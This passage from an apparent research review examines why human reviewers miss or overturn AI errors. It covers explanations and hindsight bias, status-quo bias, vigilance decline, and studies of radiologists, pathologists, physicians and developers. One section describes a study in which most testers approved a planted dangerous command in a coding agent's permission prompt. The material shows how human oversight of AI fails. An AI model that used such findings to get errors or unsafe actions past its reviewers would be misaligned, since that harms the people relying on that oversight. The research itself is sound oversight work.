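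Lane and colleagues also recorded most screeners' mouse clicks, the experiment's closest measure of checking. The number of clicks differed only marginally among the three conditions (p = 0.09), and the time people took did not differ. When GPT-4 rejected an entry on objective grounds and gave a rationale, people who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. Making about 2.7 times as many clicks was associated with 33% higher odds of passing the entry, relative to the same association in the group without AI.

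The researchers suggest that people who disagreed with a rationale looked for information to justify overruling it, and that when the grounds were subjective, the rationale made people feel less need to look. But the clicks include every use of the screening page, not just searches for evidence, and some people may have clicked around after deciding to overrule the AI. The data therefore do not establish that written reasons reduced checking.

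*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later analysis by the same team, reports that screeners agreed with the AI more when a rationale was persuasive and when its reasons were consistent across the criteria. The team suggests that people use the coherence of the story as a shortcut when deciding whether to follow the advice. This matches the second step in the hindsight route, but people could take this shortcut without believing they had already known the answer.

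The versions of the research differ on whether people given recommendations with rationales chose better entries than people with no AI. In the first version, people given recommendations alone chose better than both of these groups. In the later analysis, people chose better with either kind of AI help than without AI. In both versions, adding rationales to the recommendations did not improve the quality of people's choices.

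In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports on a more recent version, which again found that bare recommendations improved decisions and rationales did not. It concludes that rationales reduce correct overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Wright says more bluntly that people stop checking. A fall in correct overrides is good evidence that people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes, but weaker evidence that they stopped looking for them, because a screener could read the whole application and still be persuaded by the rationale. The click data from 2025 only slightly support the claim that people stopped looking. Wright also calls all 228 participants experienced evaluators, although more than two-thirds were in the non-expert group.

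### The average effect of explanations

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 33 studies in which people chose between options, some with an AI's help. ("XAI" means explainable AI.) People who had an AI's predictions with explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of that gain came from the predictions. Compared with predictions alone, explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16.

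A difference of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For the larger effect, the figure is about 64%.

Even the small benefit may be an overestimate. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk, meaning few weaknesses in how the researchers assigned participants or reported results. Haag found no significant difference between lists of the features that influenced a prediction, similar examples, and descriptions of what would have to change to alter the prediction. Haag had no category for written rationales like those at MIT Solve, so the average may not apply to chatbots.

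Explanations can also change how many errors people catch even when their average effect on accuracy is near zero. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, people accept 64 of the right answers and reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones, for 74 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 68 of the right answers but reject only 6 of the wrong ones, which also makes 74. Their accuracy is the same, but they catch 40% fewer errors. If missing an error does more harm than rejecting a right answer, the explanations have made things worse.

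Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's predictions, whether right or wrong. This can leave accuracy unchanged, so Haag's analysis, which measured accuracy, cannot distinguish it from explanations having no effect.

### Other causes of the same results

Four other causes could produce the results that hindsight bias might explain: persuasion, the cost of checking, anchoring and fluency.

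A persuaded reader might say, "I had no idea what the rule was, but that reason convinces me." A reader with hindsight bias would instead feel that they had more or less known the rule already.

The effort of checking could explain the MIT Solve results as well as the maze results, because the rationales most influenced judgements that were hard to test. Both sets of results can be explained without assuming any false belief about what people knew beforehand.

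Anchoring means starting from a figure one has seen and adjusting too little. Bernstein and colleagues describe it as one possible mechanism of hindsight bias. Someone who guessed that the Eiffel Tower was 100 metres tall, and then learned that it is 324, might work backwards from 324 and remember guessing 200. So evidence of anchoring in people's final answers doesn't show whether hindsight bias occurred.

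Fluency, the ease with which people take in a piece of text, can make the text seem true. According to Roese and Vohs, it can also make an outcome seem to have been likely all along, and only this second effect is hindsight bias. An experiment that made an AI's explanations easier to read and then counted the errors people accepted would not distinguish between the two effects.

On present evidence, persuasion and the effort of checking are enough to explain most of the results. The used-car experiment suggests persuasion or deference more than hindsight, because people switched to wrong answers even with their own answers fresh in mind. The maze experiments suggest that the effort of checking matters more. The MIT Solve results are compatible with all of the causes, including hindsight, because the screeners did not have to give a judgement before they saw the AI's. Hindsight may still contribute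 when people read an answer and its reasons together, as they normally do with a chatbot, but testing this would require an experiment that separates its effect from those of the other causes.

### An experiment to measure hindsight and checking together

An experiment could begin by asking people to guess the answers to several dozen practical questions, such as questions about passport rules, and to say how sure they are. A few days later, when they have forgotten many of their guesses, they would see an AI's answers, some of them wrong. Half would see only the answers, and half would also see reasons for them. Everyone could open the source with one click, and the researchers would log who did.

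The important step is to remind half of each group of their original guess, next to the AI's answer. Someone who can see that they guessed six months cannot easily believe they always knew it was three. The reminder should have little effect on how persuasive the reason is or how much effort it takes to open the source. Everyone guesses at the start, so the effort of guessing cannot explain any difference between the groups.

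Suppose people open the source at these rates:

| | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30% | 31% |
| Answer and reason | 22% | 28% |

The reason lowers checking by 8 percentage points without the reminder and by 3 points with it. If hindsight played no role, the two drops would be about the same. Hindsight could therefore explain the 5-point difference, but the remaining 3 points must have another cause.

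The reminder might also increase checking because some people had forgotten that their guess differed from the AI's answer. Ordinary forgetting should be about as common with a reason as without one, so comparing the two rows should remove most of its effect. The researchers could also ask people who got no reminder to recall their guesses after deciding whether to open the source. If hindsight is responsible, the recalled guesses should have moved further towards the AI's answer when it came with a reason.

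To test whether the content of the reason matters, another group could read a true but irrelevant fact of the same length, as in Yopchick and Kim's experiment. For the passport rule, this might be the year the consulate last redesigned its website. If the irrelevant fact reduced checking as much as the reason did, a coherent story could not be the cause. People might be less willing to open a source after reading a longer answer.

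## Experiments on effort, defaults and long routine

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, describe the status quo as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision". People have a status-quo bias if they choose the status quo more often than their preferences would predict. A reviewer who approves one AI output after another may have this bias, but habit, fading attention or a wish to save effort would lead to the same approvals. Experiments with reviewers suggest that people make fewer corrections when correcting takes extra effort, and that they catch fewer errors late in a long session, but none of these experiments isolates status-quo bias.

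### Four reasons to keep approving

Suppose an employee reviews an AI's draft replies to customers, with one button to send a draft and another to edit it. After a month the employee sends almost every draft unchanged, including one that promises a refund the company doesn't offer. Four causes could explain this, and a different change to the job should help with each.

| Cause | Why the employee sends the draft | What should help |
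|---|---|---|
| Preference for the default | The draft seems better than the alternatives because it is already there | Showing two versions, with neither in place |
| Effort | Editing takes two minutes and sending takes a second | Making editing as quick as sending |
| Habit | The employee clicks "send" on seeing the screen, without deciding anything | Changing the screen so that the usual click doesn't work |
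| Vigilance decrement | Attention has faded after hours of nearly faultless drafts | A break |

Nobody can tell from the employee's record of approvals which cause led to them. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a colleague who ate a ham and cheese sandwich for lunch every working day for 26 years. One day he ordered chicken salad, and he ate that every working day afterward. His orders don't show which sandwich he liked better.

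Habit and preference are especially hard to separate when people create the default themselves by repeatedly making the same choice. According to *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options*, different mental processes may contribute to such defaults, and simple experiments could fail to distinguish between them.

### Status-quo bias in ordinary choices

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one, the student had inherited money and could put it into a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, Treasury securities or municipal bonds. Some students read that the inheritance was cash. Others read that much of it was already in one of the four investments, and that the tax and commission on any change would be insignificant.

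Municipal bonds attracted 32% of the students who inherited cash. The figure was 47% when the money was already in municipal bonds, and 21% when it was in something else. Across all the questions of this kind, two equations summarised the results:

share choosing an option that is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share choosing it when another option is the status quo = 0.83 × neutral share

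An option's neutral share is the proportion of people who choose it when no option is already in place. If two options have equal neutral shares, the one already in place should win by about 59% to 41%. Unpopular options gain the most. Being the status quo would lift an option with a neutral share of 10% to about 25%, but one with a neutral share of 90% to only about 92%. If AI drafts follow the same pattern, those that few people would otherwise choose benefit most from already being in place.

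The students had no money at stake, and the effect was statistically significant at the 10% level in only 31 of 54 comparisons. But it has replicated fairly well since. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Xiao and colleagues repeated four of the scenarios and found strong support for the bias in three.

Another question measured the preference in money. Some students said how much extra rent they would pay to move their firm from an older building to a newer, more convenient one. Others started in the newer building and said how big a rent cut they would need to move to the older one. The new landlord would pay the moving costs either way. On a common scale, the newer building was worth about 10% of the rent to the first group and 22% to the second. The $12 that breaking a routine seemed to cost the passport traveller would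 be a similar cost.

People may also stick with their own decision after the reason for it has gone. In an exercise about leasing aircraft, 28 students chose a small or large fleet under a good economic forecast, then chose again under a bad one. Switching was free, but 22 kept the same fleet. Under the bad forecast, 57% of them chose the large fleet, compared with 43% of the 23 students who received the bad forecast first. The groups were small enough that this gap could be due to chance. Similarly, an employee who decided in the first week that the AI's drafts needed little checking might continue to check them lightly after the company switched to a worse model.

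Samuelson and Zeckhauser suspected that status quo bias is stronger outside the laboratory, partly because their questions always spelled out the alternatives, while in daily life people may not notice that they have a choice. This seems particularly true of checking, because an employee may see a "send" button but no prompt to look up the refund policy.

### Keeping things as they are or doing nothing

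In most of these questions, keeping the status quo also meant doing nothing. In *Status-quo and omission bias*, Ritov and Baron (1992) separated the two by adding cases in which the current arrangement would change unless the person objected. Fifty people worked through five problems, each in nine versions. Some problems involved trade-offs, such as one between two insurance policies.

Ritov and Baron looked at cases where a person chose differently in two versions of the same problem. When the versions differed only in which option required no action, 72% of these reversals favoured doing nothing. When they differed only in which option was the status quo, 51% favoured the status quo, about what would be expected by chance. Ritov and Baron conclude that at least part of the status-quo bias found in other studies is a preference for inaction.

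Some of the effect may be real, however. In the versions where people had to press a key to choose either option, 62% of reversals favoured the status quo, significantly more than half.

Regret may explain the preference for inaction. In a smaller experiment, 20 people ranked how bad unlucky characters would feel. Most thought someone who lost out by stepping in to prevent a change would feel worse than someone who lost out by letting a change happen. A reviewer may likewise expect to feel worse about changing a correct answer than about accepting a wrong one.

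If inaction matters this much, the default on an approval screen should matter too. A draft that goes out at five o'clock unless the employee stops it should get through more often than one that goes out only if the employee approves it. Some AI tools stop work until the user approves the next step, and there a preference for inaction would favour caution.

Repetition may also weaken status-quo bias. In *Can Decision Biases Improve Insurance Outcomes?*, an experiment on health insurance, people's starting position influenced how much of their costs they chose to pay themselves in the first round. In the second and third rounds, the differences between groups with different starting positions were no longer statistically significant. If a reviewer's performance gets worse over a session, this suggests a cause other than status-quo bias, although a few rounds of choosing insurance are not much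 like a day of approving drafts.

### Monitoring automation that never changes

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on long routine. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated monitor watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions that the monitor detected stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

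After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the changing one. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

The second result is evidence against an ordinary vigilance decrement. If watching the gauges had worn people out, those with nothing else to do should have done worse over time too. More likely, people with three tasks gave less attention to the one that never surprised them. They may also have formed a habit of where to look, which the changing routine would have disrupted.

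Parasuraman and colleagues wisely put "complacency" in quotation marks in their title. Someone whose automation changes in reliability every ten minutes has good reason to check it often, while someone whose automation is always, say, 90% reliable could sensibly check it less. Moray and Inagaki's objection to inferring complacency from missed failures therefore applies here.

The experiment suggests that other work matters as much as time for someone who reviews AI drafts. A reviewer who also answers the phone is more like the people with three tasks than the people with one. The experiment also suggests that an AI with a steady error rate could get less scrutiny than one whose error rate varies, even if both make as many mistakes overall.

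### Having to type the correction

Beck and colleagues (preprint 2025, journal version April 2026) ran an annotation experiment in which they made it harder to disagree with an AI. The 2,784 participants, crowdworkers in the United States, each saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a claim, such as that, "according to the AI", a company's emissions of a certain type in 2020 were 533 tonnes. Participants marked each claim correct or incorrect.

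There was no AI. The researchers wrote the claims, basing the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made in earlier work. They varied three things, which gave eight conditions:

- Half of the participants had to type the right figure whenever they marked a claim incorrect.
- Half saw only correct claims in the first three tables, and half saw only wrong ones.
- Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

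Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. These were the same for everyone, with four wrong claims and three right ones.

People who had to type a correction made fewer corrections. They accepted more of the wrong claims (undercorrection) but rejected fewer of the right ones (overcorrection). Overall they were slightly more accurate, at 68% versus 66% (p = 0.028), but that advantage disappeared in a regression that controlled for factors such as age and time spent on the task. The abstracts of both versions report the extra missed errors but not the fall in overcorrection, so someone who reads only the abstracts could easily conclude that typing made people less accurate.

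With four wrong claims and three right ones, accuracy goes up only if overcorrection falls by more than four-thirds of the rise in undercorrection. Suppose undercorrection rose by 3 percentage points. Overcorrection would have to fall by about 8.7 points for accuracy to rise by 2:

(3 × 8.7 − 4 × 3) ÷ 7 ≈ 2

In most real work, a much larger share of the AI's suggestions is right. If 5 out of 100 were wrong, the same changes would mean that people rejected about eight fewer right suggestions and accepted only 0.15 more wrong ones. If we ignore the time spent typing, the requirement would then do more harm than good only if accepting an error were at least 55 times as bad as rejecting a right answer. That could be true of a drug dose, but probably not of most emissions figures.

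The obvious explanation for the missing corrections is the effort of making them. This effort comes after the check, so it can reduce corrections even if people check just as much. But having to type a figure can also reduce corrections among people who aren't avoiding effort. Those who wrongly suspect a claim may discover that the AI's figure was right when they look for a better one, and those who rightly suspect a claim may give up and accept it if they can't work out the true figure. The researchers could have separated these explanations by asking some objectors to copy out a random number instead, which would add the typing without the search.

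Difficulty probably caused more missed errors than laziness did. Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when recognising them required understanding the rules for what counts. One correct claim required specialist knowledge of how companies account for electricity, and only 21% of participants recognised it as correct.

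Difficulty may also be why the bonus had no meaningful effect. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared systems that recommend an answer with systems that help people test hypotheses. Their 290 participants performed equally well with both, but those who received recommendations required less evidence and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible to these effects as novices. The results might be expected if a recommendation acts as a default, but a recommendation is also information, so people who have one may reasonably need less evidence of their own.

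### First impressions and attitudes to AI

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, whether the first three claims were right or wrong made no meaningful difference to how participants handled the other seven. People who had just seen three wrong claims were no better at spotting later errors than people who had seen three right ones.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found that people would pay less to use an AI tool if they had first seen it make more errors. They showed 577 people ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

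The two results are compatible. Anthis and colleagues told participants how often the tool had failed, while the people checking emissions figures had to notice the early errors themselves, and many probably missed some. Bids also measure how much people want to use a tool, which may have little to do with how carefully they check it.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes in a separate survey a week before the task. Only 1,230 of the 3,187 people who completed the survey did the task, so they filled the remaining 1,554 places with people who had not taken it. The finding on attitudes therefore rests on 44% of the 2,784 participants. Beck and colleagues say in the journal abstract that only a subset took the survey. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment.

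Among those 1,230, people who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct claims. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for demographics and time spent. They could not assign attitudes at random, so another trait, such as general carefulness, may explain why the sceptics did better. A favourable attitude is also closer to optimism about AI than to a preference for the status quo.

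The experiment provides little evidence about the effects of long routine. Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the last seven, but either practice or boredom could explain the difference. The software did not record the order in which each person saw the last seven tables, so the researchers could not test whether people missed more errors towards the end. They also acknowledge that ten tables may be too few for fatigue to show.

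### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study with much longer sessions. Claude Code is a tool in which an AI model writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it acts. To find out how well people screen these requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study.

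The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused permission. Allowing for sampling error alone, the rate for similar testers would be between about 11.5% and 15.7%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

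The decline accounts for few of the misses. If everyone had done as well as the early testers, about 179 people would have caught the command instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved it. Most people must have missed it for some reason other than a long session. They may have already formed a habit of approving prompts in their ordinary work.

Several causes could have produced the decline:

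- Attention may have faded after dozens of harmless requests.
- Approving may have become a habit during the session.
- Faster testers may have got through more prompts because they read less. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing was random.
- Testers may have learned that the prompts were nearly always safe.

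Learning of this kind could be reasonable. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for estimating the chance of an event when you start with no idea how common it is. After n harmless prompts, it puts the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1 ÷ (n + 2), which is about 14% after five prompts and 2% after 50.

On a real system, a 2% chance would still justify reading the command. Five seconds of a developer's time costs about 8 cents at $60 an hour, while a 2% chance of losing even $100 worth of work is an expected loss of $2. But these testers were in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own or real project to protect, so the low catch rate doesn't establish that they would be complacent at work.

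The results also leave out false alarms. People approve 97% of these prompts in ordinary use, but Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless ones. Suppose they refused 6% of harmless prompts early in a session and 1% late. Their sensitivity, d′, would then have been about 0.6 early and 0.7 late. They would have become less willing to object, but no worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones.

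Anthropic published the study to support replacing most of its product's permission prompts with an automated check, and a low human catch rate helps its case. The counts are simple and the vendor recorded them, so the design is the greater concern. Anthropic chose a setting in which carelessness had no consequences. It also describes the commands as clearly dangerous without listing them, so outsiders can't judge how easy the danger was to recognise. The experiment is good evidence that people can click through an obvious danger when they have little reason to care, but weaker evidence of how often developers do so with their own files.

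### What a test of status-quo bias would need

The experiments differ in which of the four causes they can identify.

| Experiment | What varied | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited portfolio | Which option was in place | Preference for the default, mixed with a preference for inaction |
| Choices with and without action | Which option was in place, and which required action | Preference for the default, but not its effect on checking |
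| Flight simulator | How steady the automation was, and the number of tasks | None of the four on its own |
| Emissions tables | Whether objecting required typing | Effort, mixed with the effect of looking for the right figure |
| Permission prompts | How many prompts came first | A decline that habit, a vigilance decrement or learning could explain |

A test of status-quo bias alone would have to vary only what is already in place. Suppose people are editing a travel guide, and two AI tools disagree about a passport rule, one giving three months and the other six. The guide already gives three months for one group of editors and six for another, and the space is blank for a third. Everyone learns that a coin toss decided what the guide gives, so nobody can take the figure's presence as a sign that it is right.

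Choosing either figure takes one click, so the effort is the same, and nothing happens until the person clicks, so they can't accept a figure by doing nothing. Each person sees only one such rule, at the start of the session, before habit or tiredness can set in. They can open the official source with one click, and the researchers log who does.

If people choose a figure more often when it is already in the guide, they have a status-quo bias. If they also open the source less often than people who see a blank space, the bias reduces checking. An experiment would need about 130 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on choices as large as the one Samuelson and Zeckhauser found, 59% against 41%. The effect on checking could be much smaller, and detecting it could take far more people.

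Each group should consist of different people. *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* explains that someone who answers the neutral version first may treat that answer as the status quo in the next version, while someone who sees the status-quo version first may read the neutral one differently. The researchers could also ask participants how likely each figure is to be right, much as Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel (2004) asked people to rate how attractive policies were in *Loss Aversion and Status-Quo Label Bias*. A rating doesn't require people to choose between keeping and changing something, so a preference for inaction shouldn't affect it.

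Status-quo bias might affect what reviewers do with the result of a check rather than whether they check. In *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain*, people chose between pairs of items while researchers scanned their brains. The researchers modelled each decision as a build-up of evidence towards one of the options. The bias towards a default option was best explained by a starting point closer to that option, and it was unrelated to where people looked. If the same is true of reviewers, they might study the source just as carefully when a figure is already in the guide, but need less evidence to keep the figure than to replace it.

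A second experiment could test the effects of a long routine by showing the dangerous command at random as either the 5th or the 60th prompt. Before the 60th, some testers would take a break, which should reverse a vigilance decrement but not a habit. For others, the "approve" and "deny" buttons would move, which should interrupt a habit without providing rest. About 100 testers in each group would be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%. If a break raised the late catch rate only from 5% to 10%, detecting the improvement would take about 430 in each group. Testers would also need to lose something, such as part of their fee, if they approved the dangerous command.

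## Experiments with trained professionals

Many participants in experiments on AI advice are students or crowdworkers, who may miss mistakes because they don't know the subject. The most experienced doctors and programmers often catch more, but even they accept many wrong outputs. They also reject right outputs, and in one experiment they lost more correct answers that way than by accepting wrong ones.

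### How much experience helps

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest estimate comes from a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks, with help from a category supposedly suggested by an AI.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
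|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

To check correctly, the radiologists had to read the mammogram and compare their reading with the suggestion. They could do this because they had the image and reading mammograms is their job.

Inexperienced radiologists gave the wrong category to 20.3% of the mammograms with a right suggestion, so they must have overridden good advice in those cases. They gave the right category to 19.8% of those with a wrong suggestion. On this evidence, they were no more likely to override a wrong suggestion than a right one, though some may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then picked another wrong category.

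Very experienced radiologists overrode 17.7% of the right suggestions and at least 45.5% of the wrong ones. Experience seems to have made them better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, because if it had only made them more inclined to reject suggestions, they would have rejected more of the right ones too. However, 27 people in three groups are too few to measure how much better they became.

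A later study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, looked at why doctors change their minds. Radiology residents sometimes kept their rating and changed only their confidence in it. They said they did this mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. An AI's output may therefore reassure a doctor who hasn't looked at the image again.

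### Overturned judgements in pathology

Researchers can count the correct judgements that wrong advice overturns only if they know what each professional would have decided alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) recorded this for 28 people who work in pathology. Twenty-five were pathologists, and 15 had more than 15 years' experience.

Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in an image of tissue were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Participants assessed 20 images alone, then assessed the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

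The AI was a working model, so its mistakes were real, not simulated. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because the researchers had trained it on only one of the three image collections they used. Pathologists could check it by zooming in and comparing the tissue with the AI's markings of detected cells. This was feasible without the countdown, but nobody could have counted the cells in the ten seconds it allowed.

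Rosbach and colleagues measured two effects separately:

- They counted **automation bias** only when a pathologist's first estimate was on the right side of 25%, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the second estimate was on the wrong side too. Direct DNA sequencing requires about 25% tumour cells.
- They measured **anchoring** by how far the second estimate moved towards the AI's, whether or not it crossed 25%.

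Suppose the true figure is 30%. A pathologist who first estimates 32%, sees the AI's estimate of 12% and then changes to 22% shows both effects. If the true figure is 70%, a pathologist who moves from 72% to 62% after seeing the AI's estimate of 52% shows only anchoring.

In 67 of the 560 AI-aided judgements, participants crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. They corrected a wrong judgement 29 times and overturned a right one 38 times, and those 38 cases give the reported automation bias rate of 7%. Although slightly more of these changes were wrong than right, the estimates became more accurate on average. Without the countdown, for example, the mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

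The 7% could be misleading in either direction. It is a share of all 560 judgements, including those where bad advice could not have overturned a correct judgement because the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong. If pathologists received wrong advice after a correct first judgement in 140 cases, they would have changed to the wrong answer in 27% of them.

However, some of the 38 reversals may have been unrelated to the AI. No group repeated the task without the AI, and people often give a different estimate when they see the same image two weeks later. A chance change from 27% to 23% would count as automation bias if the AI's estimate was also below 25%.

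The same problem affects the anchoring result. A statistical model of the second estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to the pathologist's first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. But the second estimates of a pathologist who ignored the AI would still tend to rise and fall with its predictions, because both depend on the same tissue. Giving the AI some weight can also be reasonable. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that people should move about halfway towards well-intentioned, independent advice. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the pathologist's, and 0.30 when it was further away.

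**Time pressure** did not change how often wrong advice overturned a right judgement, which happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without. The average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe. With so few cases and such varied errors, the difference could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that people relied on the AI more in general with the countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its answer), reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). Relying on it more may be sensible for someone with ten seconds to judge a whole image.

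Time limits can also make people rush more than they need to. In Haduong and Smith's *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), crowdworkers had 30 seconds to judge whether a hotel review was genuine. They used only about 20 seconds and were less accurate than without the limit.

**More experienced** participants relied less on the AI. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level experience scale, which implies a difference of 0.18 between the least and most experienced, although only two participants had less than five years' experience. Unlike the mammography figures, this doesn't show better judgement, because the measure counts movement towards both good and bad advice. Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident when they had the AI relied on it more, though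 agreeing with the AI may have made them confident.

### When doctors have something to check against

An image contains most of what a radiologist or pathologist needs to check the AI's answer, but a physician who receives a suggested diagnosis may have to look up more information.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The physicians could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside conventional diagnostic resources. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

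Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning. Those with the original advice averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed advice averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If all of the loss came from the three flawed cases, it was about 28 points per flawed case. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the physicians who read the flawed advice may have lost more.

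To catch an error, physicians had to compare the suggested diagnosis with the facts of the case and, where necessary, with a reference source. They had the resources to do this and an average of 12.5 minutes per case. They had also completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, but the trial can't show whether the course helped because all of them had taken it.

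Qazi and colleagues conclude that the flawed advice induced automation bias. But no group worked without AI, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from bad advice with the help that the other group got from good advice. A physician who ignored a flawed recommendation and then made their own mistake would have widened the gap without any automation bias.

Other studies of physicians point the same way:

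- *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.
- In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians tended to give biased AI responses neutral or negative ratings, but their own answers often stayed the same or got worse after they read them. Staying the same is a failure only if the first answer was wrong.

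Physicians in these trials could skip checking the AI's output, but in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) required 46 dermatology physicians to check. The physicians answered each of 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited. They had to judge whether each passage supported the AI's answer before keeping or changing their own.

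In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

To check correctly, these physicians had to notice that a passage was about the right disease or drug but didn't establish the answer. They had the text, with the relevant sentences highlighted, but the instructions ruled out other sources. They read the source and still accepted the wrong answer, so expertise in the subject was not enough to make the check succeed.

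The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing the AI's answer. Some may have decided the AI was right and then read the passages generously, so the ratings may partly reflect their trust in the answer.

### The cost of rejecting good advice

In the same experiment, physicians lost more accuracy by rejecting the AI's right answers than by accepting its wrong ones. In 171 cases, the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, and in 61 of these the physician still failed to reach the right answer. There were only 17 cases in which a physician gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with the AI, but would have been 87.5% if they had accepted all its answers.

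This doesn't show that the physicians should have stopped checking, because the 17 lost answers could matter more than the 61 missed corrections if the AI's errors were more dangerous than the physicians' own. The questions came from exams and didn't measure harm to patients.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 improves physicians' diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it.

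Under-reliance could explain why the physicians benefited so little from the model's advantage. But they may also have asked it the wrong questions or left out important details, in which case they would never have seen the good answers it gave on its own.

The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the topic find algorithm aversion, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. If so, experts' caution may protect them from some wrong advice but also lead them to reject good advice. In an experiment where the AI is always wrong, this caution would be indistinguishable from skill at spotting errors.

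### Programmers reviewing code

Programmers can often test an AI's output by running it, which doctors can't do with a diagnosis. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 professional developers to review small programs containing planted problems. For each program, the developers started with a review by ChatGPT, a supposedly automated review that identified every planted problem, or no review.

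The developers kept 89% of the points ChatGPT raised. This figure reflects only what they considered valid, so it isn't an error rate. They also looked mainly at the parts of the code that the automated review mentioned, while developers who started without one varied widely in where they found problems.

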